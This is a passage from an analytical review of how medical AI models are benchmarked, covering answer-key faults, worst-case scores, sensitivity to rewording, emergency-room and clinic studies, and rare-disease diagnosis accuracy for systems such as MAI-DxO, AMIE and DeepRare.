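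The evidence on answer keys is mixed for the set-up view. Faulty questions explain two fifths of o1's misses on MedQA, but that is only two percentage points. The effect was roughly ten times as large on the medical calculation test that Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited. Measuring it on another test requires checking that test's answer key.

Models seldom flag these faults. Of the 26 questions, o1 and o3-mini flagged none, and the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 Pro flagged six. Failing to mention a missing scan would be a real mistake in a clinic, so a faulty question can still show whether a model flags the fault, even though the question's answer is useless for scoring.

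### Averages that hide failures

A model can have a high mean score and still fail badly on a few cases. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 690 written scenarios. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, which the team did by changing the wording or the patient's demographics, leaving out context and adding conflicting details. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. A single zero lowers the mean of 690 scores by less than 0.002, which is too little to notice. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the second-lowest mean, 0.887, but its lowest score was 0.53, the same as GPT-5's.

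Feier and colleagues conclude that the spread of scores and the worst score are better indicators of clinical reliability than the mean. The mean isn't enough, but the minimum is a poor replacement because it depends on one answer and can fall but never rise as cases are added. GPT-5 had no zeros in 690 scenarios. By the rule of three, its true rate of complete failure could still be as high as one in 230, which would produce an average of three zeros in a test of this size. The data therefore can't show that GPT-5 is safer than Claude Opus 4.1 in this respect. It would be more useful to report the share of answers below some safety threshold, with an interval, and to rerun the failed scenarios to see whether they fail every time, which is the kind of question pass^k addresses.

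The results also call for caution because all nine authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells AI software for healthcare, and because GPT-5 did the first round of grading while also being one of the models tested. Human reviewers checked 10% of the responses, including all the high-risk ones, and made most of their corrections in safety-critical cases such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 had tended to give too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. The scenarios are also spread over more than 150 subcategories, with fewer than five in each on average, so the results show little about exactly where a model is unsafe.

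### When sensitivity depends on the dataset

Both accuracy and the effect of rewording a case vary with the test set. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models and physicians change their advice when someone alters only the patient's gender or tone.

The 1,954 cases came from four sources. AskDocs consists of patients' posts on a Reddit forum. OncQA pairs each invented summary of a cancer patient with a message from the patient. The Script Concordance Tests (SCT) give a short scenario, a possible action and a new finding. The fourth source combines licensing-exam questions with dermatology cases. For each case, a model or physician answered three yes-or-no questions: should the patient manage the problem at home, should they come in, and do they need a test, referral or other resource?

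GPT-4o then rewrote the cases in up to four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, made the tone more colourful, or made it more uncertain. The edits were small. One colourful version changed "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The team made no gender changes to cases containing words such as "pregnant" or "prostate", and changed the tone only in AskDocs and OncQA, where patients speak for themselves.

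Ten physicians judged 671 of the cases, with three independent readings of every version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority vote on the original text served as the right answer. Five models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and MedGemma 27B) answered each version three times, and the team took the majority of those answers. All five models were well behind the best models of September 2026. The study's headline count is 226,191 model responses, but these are clustered because they all come from fewer than 2,000 cases.

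The table gives accuracy on the original text, averaged over the three questions. The figures in brackets are the changes in percentage points after a gender swap.

| Source | Physicians | GPT-4o | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskDocs | 88.1 (−4.4) | 89.9 (−5.4) | 86.1 (−7.9) | 85.8 (−13.2) | 73.2 (−15.3) | 69.5 (+0.8) |
| OncQA | 89.9 (−2.7) | 90.8 (−4.8) | 91.4 (−4.6) | 89.1 (−8.6) | 83.3 (−7.4) | 85.6 (+0.6) |
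| SCT | 92.0 (−2.5) | 92.1 (−1.2) | 91.7 (−0.8) | 95.5 (−5.3) | 82.2 (−14.8) | 77.0 (−2.8) |
| Exam and dermatology | 91.1 (−0.9) | 92.7 (−2.1) | 90.8 (−0.4) | 89.3 (−9.6) | 76.9 (−15.0) | 71.5 (−4.5) |

On the original text, MedGemma's accuracy differs by 16 points between the forum posts and the cancer messages. A different model leads on OncQA and on SCT than on the other two sources. However, OncQA has only 58 physician-labelled cases, and the gap between its top two models could easily be due to chance.

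The bracketed figures support the paper's conclusion that robustness is not a fixed property of a model. Llama lost almost 8 points on the forum posts but less than 1 on the exam and dermatology cases, so it would have looked robust if tested only on exam-style text. DeepSeek lost about 15 points on three of the four sources, including both sets of tidy clinical scenarios, so its weakness depends less on the dataset than Llama's does. Forum posts did not always cause the largest drop. When the tone became more colourful, Qwen lost 14.4 points on the AskDocs forum posts and 19.6 on OncQA, while MedGemma became slightly more accurate on OncQA.

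The mix of correct answers in a test set also affects the score. For each of the three questions, one answer was much more common than the other, and a program that always gave the common answer would have scored about 84% or 85%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases, as if the set contained equal numbers of both. Over the whole set, Llama and Qwen had almost the same ordinary accuracy, 89.7% and 89.9%, but their balanced accuracy was about 71% and 88%. On whether the patient should come in, Llama's figures imply that it was right on about 98% of cases with the common answer and on fewer than 40% of the others. It would therefore be much less accurate in a clinic where the two answers were equally common.

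Gourabathina and colleagues point out in their appendix that comparing the tone results with the pooled baseline is misleading, because the baseline covers all four sources but only AskDocs and OncQA have versions with a changed tone. Qwen's accuracy on colourful text is 19 points below the pooled baseline, but about 16 points below its baseline on the same two sources. The other 3 points come from leaving out easier cases.

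Some edits may have changed the medical facts, so the team also repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over all four kinds of edit, DeepSeek still lost 14.2 points and Qwen 13.0, while GPT-4o lost 3.6, Llama 3.5 and MedGemma 1.3. Physicians gained 0.8. The models' losses are informative, but the physicians' gain is not evidence that they are steady, because the team kept only cases where their majority verdict did not change.

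The full results are a fairer comparison, and there physicians changed less than most of the models did. The design probably exaggerates the physicians' losses, because each physician's answer to the original text was one of the three votes that decided the right answer. This raised their baseline, while their answers to the rewritten text had no such influence. MedGemma was steadier than the physicians on some sources, but its baseline was so low that this would be of little use to a clinic.

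The models recommended too much care in some cases and too little in others. Overall, they recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording the patient's message often made this worse. When a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch described it more hesitantly, all five models switched to recommending a test or other resource that the physicians thought unnecessary. When a cancer patient who had had pain swallowing for a week wrote a little more hesitantly, four of the five stopped recommending both a visit and a test, although the physicians still wanted both.

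## Does accuracy carry over to unselected patients and unedited text?

Early results on real hospital records were poor. Hager and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat and four related models on their 2,400 abdominal cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They also asked four hospital doctors to diagnose 80 of the patients. With all the relevant findings provided in advance, the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points below that of the doctors, who diagnosed roughly nine in ten patients correctly. Some of the same models had matched ChatGPT on licensing exams, so their exam results were a poor predictor of their accuracy on these patients.

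When three of the models had to request each examination and test, their accuracy fell another 11 to 13 points, to between 46% and 55%. They often gave a diagnosis without asking for a scan. They also had trouble with basic reading. When given laboratory results with their normal ranges, Llama 2 Chat recognised only half of the high results as high and about a quarter of the low ones as low.

The order of the information also affected accuracy. Hager's team presented the physical examination, laboratory results and scan reports in every possible order, and Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18 points between the best order and the worst. The other two models' accuracy varied by up to 8 and 5 points on a single disease. Extra information often lowered accuracy. Llama 2 Chat did 21.6 points better on pancreatitis when it had only the laboratory results and the patient's history,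 and 18.5 points better on cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) when it had only the scan reports and the history. The best order and the most useful test differed between diseases, so a doctor would have needed a good idea of the diagnosis to choose the best inputs for the model.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old. The team could not test even GPT-4, since the database's terms of use barred them from sending records to commercial services. They also tidied the real records, keeping only the first value of each laboratory test, cutting the radiologists' conclusions, blanking any remaining mention of the diagnosis, and dropping patients who had no abdominal scan or physical examination. The doctors read the same tidied records as the models, so messy text can't explain the gap between them.

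### Random patients in an emergency room

Brodeur and colleagues ran their emergency-room experiment at the same hospital with a much stronger model, OpenAI's o1. The table shows how often each list of possible diagnoses contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it (4 or 5 on the Bond scale). The figures in brackets are patients out of 76, worked out from the percentages.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
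|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Evaluation by the emergency doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage, eight at the second point and two at admission. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at the third. The lead probably narrowed because the text contained more information by admission. Brodeur and colleagues explain in their preprint that the triage text held little more than age, sex, the main complaint, vital signs, a nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. By admission it included the admitting doctor's own assessment and plan, from which a reader could take the diagnosis.

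The team used the same threshold on 70 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* conference cases, where o1-preview reached 88.6%. The emergency score is 7 points lower than that at admission and more than 21 points lower at triage. Several differences between the tests may contribute to these gaps. The two models are closely related but not identical. The emergency lists stopped at five diagnoses, while the published examples of o1-preview's conference lists run to seven or eight. More importantly, a conference write-up contains the information needed to reach the answer, whereas the team took the emergency patients' final diagnoses from the whole record, including follow-up visits. The two physicians also missed many diagnoses when given the same text, so much of the shortfall probably comes from missing information rather than a weakness of the model.

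The same two physicians on the team settled the final diagnoses and graded the lists. To hide who had written each list, software extracted the diagnoses, spelled out abbreviations and cut the list to five entries. An emergency physician compared 100 processed lists with the originals and found one error. The graders also tried to guess who had written each list, and the paper calls the blinding successful because they mostly answered "can't tell".

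One grader correctly identified the author of 15.2% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, only about 1% were wrong guesses, so this grader probably recognised the author of about one list in six. The other grader guessed on fewer than 6% of lists and was right about half the time. Only a strong bias on the lists that the first grader recognised could produce a nine-patient lead, but a mild one could produce the two-patient lead at admission.

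The moderate agreement between the graders (kappa 0.51) is a smaller problem. They used a six-point scale, but the headline figures depend only on whether a list scored at least 4, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 doesn't affect them. The graders also settled their differences by discussion. Random grading errors would make all three scores noisier and tend to shrink a real gap rather than create one.

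A more important caveat is that the model was compared with two specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors, and they read the record without seeing the patient. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that a press release saying the model had outperformed doctors in emergency-room decisions was too optimistic, because the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. The team largely agrees, writing in its paper that emergency decisions are often less about naming the disease than about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. A doctor at the bedside can also see how distressed a patient is, which the text may not convey.

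A model with a higher average score can still miss the most dangerous conditions. Brodeur's team checked for this on 18 of their teaching vignettes, each with a list of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. In the median case, o1-preview named 92% of the listed diagnoses at triage, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, attending physicians or trainees named. The team did not report this measure for the emergency patients.

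The model's largest lead in the paper came from cleaned-up cases. On Grey Matters, a set of five vignettes about treatment decisions, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual references. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter posted by allenlimd in response to the paper, calls the emergency experiment "well-engineered" but argues that this 55-point gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than the physicians. On the randomly chosen patients, the lead was between 3 and 20 points, depending on the physician and the stage. The tasks differ too much to show that curation caused the larger lead, but the smaller figures are the better guide to what a hospital could expect.

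All of these patients came from one hospital, which also supplied Hager's records and hosted the clinic study described below. If doctors there write unusually full notes, all three results could look better than they would elsewhere. In the South African study by Bassett and colleagues, the models also outscored ward doctors at a very different hospital, although that team had filtered its cases.

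### Cases that the system must investigate

In the Boston experiment, hospital staff had already chosen the questions and ordered the tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system could do both. The team, at Microsoft AI, turned 304 consecutive *New England Journal of Medicine* cases published between 2017 and 2025 into interactive exercises. The player, either a doctor or a model, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and who has not improved on antibiotics. At each turn the player asks questions, orders tests or commits to a final diagnosis.

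A separate model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. It does not interpret results. At first it answered "not available" when the published case did not mention a test, but this revealed which lines of enquiry were unproductive, so the team had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

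Another model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because a diagnosis that close would lead to largely the same treatment. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would have cost at one large American health system, plus $300 for each visit.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, is an orchestrator, which means software that organises how a model works through a case. A single model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of hypotheses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper options and a fifth checks for mistakes. The 2025 preprint gave these results:

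| | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 was far more accurate than the physicians, but its tests cost more than two and a half times as much. The panel cut that cost by about 70% and left accuracy almost unchanged. This supports the set-up view on one point, since the better set-up largely stopped o3 from ordering too many tests. Accuracy rose more for other models, and the average gain across the models that Nori and colleagues tried was 11 points.

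*Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, with stronger doctors for comparison and a second set of cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on the teaching cases, while physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. The preprint had reported accuracy four times that of doctors, but the ratio fell to about 2.3 when doctors could look things up, as they can at work.

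The second set consists of more typical emergency cases, which The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes as scenarios from a major database of emergency room admissions. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and physicians 47%, a lead of 33 points, compared with a 47-point lead on the teaching cases when doctors had references. One would expect a smaller lead on ordinary patients if rare and puzzling cases favour a system trained on text about far more diseases than any doctor has read about.

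A score of 47% is low for doctors on typical emergency cases. In the Boston experiment, physicians who read finished notes scored between 50% and 79%, though on different patients. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from the format, which requires doctors to get the details of a case by typing requests to a chatbot. The physicians also worked alone, whereas in a hospital they would normally consult a specialist about a difficult case.

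The benchmark is a good test of how a system chooses questions and medical tests, but a weak test of how it copes with messy information. The gatekeeper replies in clear clinical language and invents missing results that agree with the rest of the case. Real patients may misremember a date or leave out a medicine, and two hospital notes may contradict each other. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older tests by telling Reuters that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The gatekeeper doesn't provide such a summary, but it answers more reliably than most patients would.

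### Patients with little or nothing wrong

Neither the teaching cases nor the Boston sample included people who turned out to be well, so they can't be used to measure how often a system would raise a false alarm. The false alarm rate matters as much to a clinic as accuracy on sick patients.

Suppose that a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have a serious disease, and a system correctly flags 18 of the 20. If it also flags 5% of the other 980, it raises 49 false alarms, and 27% of its warnings are right. If it flags 30% of them, it raises 294 false alarms, and only 6% of its warnings are right. In general, the share of warnings that are right is

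$$\frac{pS}{pS+(1-p)F}$$

where *p* is the share of patients who have the disease, *S* is the share of those patients whom the system flags, and *F* is the share of everyone else whom it flags. In a test set where every patient is seriously ill, *p* is 1 and *F* drops out of the formula. The two systems in the example would get exactly the same score on it.

Scoring by lists also hides false alarms. In the Boston experiment, a list of five diagnoses got full marks if one was right, even if the other four were alarming and wrong. In a clinic, each wrong diagnosis might lead to a blood test or a scan, or frighten the patient. Testing on severely ill patients can also overstate *S*, because a disease is often easier to recognise once the patient is ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

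The best evidence on milder illness comes from a clinic study of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, which ran on Gemini 2.5 models. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it between April and November 2025 in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess. Adults with an urgent-care appointment first had a text conversation with AMIE, which asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Their doctor or nurse practitioner then received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it.

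A hundred patients completed the conversation, and 98 of them went on to the appointment. Eight weeks later, three physicians used each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list of up to seven for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), among the first three for 73 (75%) and in first place for 55 (56%). Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists about as highly as the clinicians', and their ratings of the proposed care's safety and appropriateness did not differ significantly. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. This is consistent with o3's expensive testing in Microsoft's benchmark and with Brodeur's remark that o1 tended to suggest unnecessary tests.

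The comparison favoured the clinicians, because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's summary first. But the 90% figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the clinician's own judgement. The clinician had often already seen AMIE's list. In 44 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they had been able to look at the transcript or summary before the visit. If AMIE's suggestion influenced the diagnosis, AMIE's answer was partly being compared with itself. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the diagnoses without a confirming test, though such illnesses may also be simpler.

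These patients were milder cases than those in the Boston emergency room, but they were not a random sample of the clinic's patients. The 98 patients analysed account for about 7% of the 1,452 urgent-care visits the practice scheduled during the study. The team accepted only English speakers with a single complaint and a computer, and it excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health problems. People over 60 made more than half of all the urgent-care visits, but only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or older. Robustness most needs testing on older patients. The supervising physicians noted that these patients often needed long conversations because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories.

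Supervisors didn't have to stop any of the 100 conversations, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. They stepped in with a comment three times, once to correct AMIE after it told a patient that a past operation was still in the future. The team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because the system had become slow, so the results combine two models.

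Other chatbots already work with patients under supervision. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, and Therabot. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, while Therabot's staff monitor all its messages and contact patients when a reply is inappropriate. Both projects reported few interventions. Hippocratic AI's agents carry out only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and hand over to nurses. Results from such services show how well a model and its supervisors do together, so they can't show how well the model would do alone.

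The AMIE study had no control group, so it can't show whether the chatbot left patients better off. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess, according to The Express Tribune. Some of those patients will be sent home, so researchers could finally count false alarms. EconoTimes reports that physicians will evaluate the patients independently, which would avoid the circularity in AMIE's score. Microsoft has not given a start date.

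### Text as patients and doctors write it

To measure how much unedited text matters, researchers have to change the text while keeping the patient the same. When Hager's team deleted every normal laboratory result, the models' accuracy generally improved. Small changes to the instructions also affected accuracy. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points and lowered the accuracy of another model, WizardLM, on cholecystitis by 10.6 points.

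The rewording experiments by Gourabathina and colleagues showed that newer models differ widely in how well they cope with informal writing. In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5 was good at finding the facts in noisy accounts but less reliable when a case contradicted itself. A hospital can filter out normal laboratory results automatically, but contradictions are harder to remove because someone first has to work out which statement is true.

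All of these tests gave the model a fixed text and one chance to interpret it. The patients in the AMIE study also typed in their own words, but the chatbot could ask what they meant. Before offering any diagnosis, it summarised what they had said and invited corrections. This probably makes it less sensitive to spelling and phrasing than a model that reads a single message, though the study did not test that directly. The participants were also fairly comfortable with technology, with 46% giving themselves the highest possible scores for using it, and just over half reported high health literacy.

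A conversation can also correct the reason for a visit recorded in the chart. The team had to exclude two patients partway through their chats, one because of a pregnancy and the other because of a mental health problem. Both patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason in their charts, so a model that had only the chart would have started from the wrong complaint.

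## Does accuracy hold for rare diseases?

A disease usually counts as rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. Doctors have identified more than 7,000 such diseases. Together these affect over 300 million people, who often wait more than five years for a diagnosis, according to Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*.

A model may have only a handful of case reports to learn from about a rare disease. Researchers describe roughly 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year, so some are too new to appear in the training data. Many rare diseases also look alike. The diagnostic system that Zhao's team built often confused a disorder of the CTCF gene with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which causes similar features. The model also has to choose among thousands of diseases. Doctors face the same difficulties, so on the trials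 view a model should keep its lead over them on rare diseases even if its own accuracy falls.

### Scoring a ranked list

In most of these tests the model returns a ranked list of possible diseases. Top-1 accuracy, also called Recall@1, is the share of patients whose correct diagnosis comes first on the list. Top-10 accuracy is the share whose correct diagnosis is anywhere in the first ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also gives partial credit for position:

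$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

*C* is the number of patients, and *r*ᵢ is the position of the correct diagnosis on patient *i*'s list. A patient whose correct diagnosis is missing from the list adds zero.

Suppose a model ranks the right disease first, third and eighth for three patients and misses it for a fourth. Its top-1 accuracy is 25%, its top-10 accuracy is 75%, and its MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 1/8 + 0)/4, or 0.36. If the second patient's disease moved up from third to second, the MRR would rise to 0.41 and the other two scores would stay the same. Top-10 accuracy is more useful if a geneticist will check every candidate, and top-1 accuracy is more useful if people will act on the first disease listed.

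### Two large tests on published cases

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, tested seven models on published reports of 5,213 patients with 378 different genetic diseases. Curators had turned each report into a phenopacket, a standard file that lists the patient's signs, symptoms and test findings in the fixed vocabulary of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). A program turned each file into a short description averaging 16 HPO terms, and the model gave a list of diagnoses in response.

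The team ran the same cases through Exomiser, a conventional program that many genetics laboratories use. Exomiser can combine a patient's findings with DNA data, but here it received only the findings and compared them with stored profiles of known diseases.

| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best general model | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
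| Meditron3-70B, the best medical model | 19% | 28% | 31% |

The same model, o1-preview, reached 88.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* conference cases, but those were full narratives, and graders gave credit for a very close diagnosis anywhere on the model's list. The rare-disease marking was not especially harsh, though. Software matched each answer to a disease catalogue and accepted the general disease without its genetic subtype, because the models had no DNA data. The software left only about one answer in twenty unmatched.

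The team includes members of the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser. They made their data and prompts public, so others can check the comparison. A subtler problem is that Exomiser's disease profiles and the test cases both come from the medical literature.

A companion study, *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B on 4,917 such cases in ten languages. GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy was 19.9% in English and ranged from 16.9% (Japanese) to 20.6% (Dutch) in the other nine languages. Meditron3-70B scored 15.4% in English and between 13.4% and 16.9% in the other languages.

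These results are steady but low. In English, GPT-4o's list did not contain the right disease for 69% of the patients. The percentages exclude cases where GPT-4o gave no diagnosis, which happened once in English and 247 times in Japanese. If those cases count as failures, the Japanese score drops to 16.1%.

The study also tests only a narrow kind of language ability. Experts had already translated the HPO terms, a template supplied the sentences, and the models answered in English. A Turkish doctor's hurried note would be a harder test than a list of Turkish medical terms. GPT-4o's averages were similar across languages, but it may not have solved the same cases in each.

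### Why the results vary so much

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases in total. Pooled top-1 accuracy was 43.3% (95% interval 35.1% to 51.6%), but individual results ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between results that is not due to chance, was 99.6%. Because the results vary so much, the pooled figure is a poor guide to how accurate a particular system would be in a particular clinic.

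Accuracy varied partly because the systems differed. Those with search tools, several reasoning steps or extra training averaged 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for models used alone. The choice of test cases appeared to matter even more. Pooled accuracy was 52.0% on RareBench, which collects cases from several public sources, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, which supplied the cases for Reese and Chimirri.

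The reviewers link this gap to how rare the diseases are. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million make up 52.8% of those in the Phenopacket Store and 29.3% of those in RareBench. In a set of Chinese cases where they make up only 1.7%, the one model tested scored 64.5%. This is the case-mix effect described earlier, with the sets differing in how rare their diseases are.

But the 30-point gap overstates the effect of rarity. The RareBench average includes systems with tools, while both Phenopacket Store results come from models used alone. For models alone, the best scores were 32% to 46% on RareBench and 20% to 24% on the Phenopacket Store. Rarity doesn't fully explain the remaining gap either. A third set, drawn from recent case reports, has about the same share of very rare diseases as RareBench, yet models alone scored only 16% to 20% on it. This third set has one case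 per disease, while RareBench has several, so a few well-known diseases can raise the RareBench score.

Splitting one test set by how common the diseases are is a fairer way to measure the effect of rarity. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) did this with 2,000 cases from the Phenopacket Store, so every case was in the same format. The table gives top-1 accuracy for diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000 and for rarer ones.

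| System | At least 1 in 100,000 | Rarer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Exomiser, without DNA data | 21.2% | 13.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, came within about ten points of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the less rare diseases. On the rarer ones, its accuracy was about a fifth as high. A hospital that compared the two models only on the less rare diseases would badly underestimate how much accuracy it loses by choosing the small one. A few diseases with many patients account for some of the drop, but when Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the small models were still two to six times less accurate on the rarer group.

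DeepSeek-V4-Pro also beat Exomiser in both groups, whereas Exomiser beat the older models in Reese's test. The comparison is slightly uneven because Exomiser had to name the gene while the models named the disease, and because DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning returned answers for only 849 of the 939 rarer cases. It still scores about 20% if the missing answers count as wrong.

One might hope to make a weak model useful by acting only on its most confident answers. Jiang and colleagues show that this has a ceiling. If a model is right in a fraction *p* of cases and a clinic acts on a fraction *c* of them, the share of those answers that are right cannot exceed

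$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{c}\right)$$

Llama 3.1 8B gets 4.6% of the rarer cases right. If a clinic acted only on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, more than half of them would be wrong, even if every correct answer ranked above every incorrect one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets enough of the rarer cases right that this limit does not rule out the same policy.

### One common disease and one rare one

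Most rare-disease tests contain no common diseases for comparison. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Each model first read the medical history and listed three possible diagnoses. It then received the examination and test results and gave a final answer.

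| Model | COPD, first guess | COPD, final | Rare disease, first guess | Rare disease, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

The extra information helped far more with the rare disease, partly because the COPD scores had little room to rise. It cut Doubao's gap between the two diseases from 46 points to 11, but Kimi's only from 79 to 68. The models scored almost the same on COPD, so a test of only common diseases would have missed the largest difference between them. MRR showed the same pattern, ranging from 0.82 to 0.89 for COPD and from 0.10 to 0.39 for the rare disease.

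The researchers sorted the mistakes on the rare disease by type. The most common mistake was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal test result that should have ruled out a diagnosis. In other cases, a model identified the telltale signs but still chose a more common disease, which is close to what the shortcut view predicts.

The study is small. With 28 cases, Doubao's 79% has a Wilson interval from about 60% to 90%, and the team ran each case only once. Two diseases can't represent all common and all rare ones, and relapsing polychondritis affects several organs at once, which would make it hard to recognise even if it were common. The COPD scores may also overstate the models' accuracy, because the test had no similar patients with a different disease. A model that answered "COPD" for every breathless older smoker would do well.

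More information helps most when a patient arrives with only a few recorded findings. *HPOQuest* (Zaripova, Navab and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a ranked list of diseases and asks the follow-up question most likely to distinguish between them. When the system started with few findings, its questions raised top-1 accuracy by up to 30 points across four sets of patients. A test that supplies a fixed list of findings therefore measures only part of what a system could do in a clinic, where it can ask for more.

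### DeepRare and the five physicians

The best-known claim that AI can beat specialists at rare diseases concerns DeepRare, a system that Zhao and colleagues built and described in *Nature* in February 2026. It is an agent system in which a central model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, directs several others and keeps a shared record of their findings.

It first converts a patient's notes into HPO terms. Its agents then search the web, medical papers and rare-disease databases, look for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 solved cases, and run older diagnostic programs. If DNA data is available, another agent uses Exomiser to rank the patient's gene variants. The central model drafts a list of diseases, searches for evidence on each one and discards those that don't fit. If none remain, it searches again more widely. The final list includes links to the evidence.

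The comparison with doctors used 163 patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Five physicians, each with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases, received the same HPO terms as DeepRare. They could use search engines but not AI. DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 64.4% of the patients and in its top five for 78.5%. The physicians averaged 54.6% and 65.6%.

This supports the trials view, with some reservations. The team started with 200 cases and dropped 37 because physicians judged that the outpatient notes contained too little information. That is sensible for a fair comparison, but a clinic can't drop such patients. The physicians also worked from a list of software-extracted terms, without the original notes or the patient, which is an unfamiliar way for doctors to work. The 54.6% figure is an average, so at least one of the five did that well or better.

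DeepRare's accuracy without DNA data depended heavily on which patients it saw:

| Patients | Cases | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| MyGene2, shared by families and researchers | 146 | 74% |
| Xinhua Hospital, the physician comparison | 163 | 64.4% |
| Xinhua Hospital, full test set | 975 | 58% |
| LIRICAL, from published papers | 370 | 56% |
| Xinhua Hospital, patients with DNA data | 168 | 39.9% |
| Hunan Children's Hospital | 162 | 33.3% |
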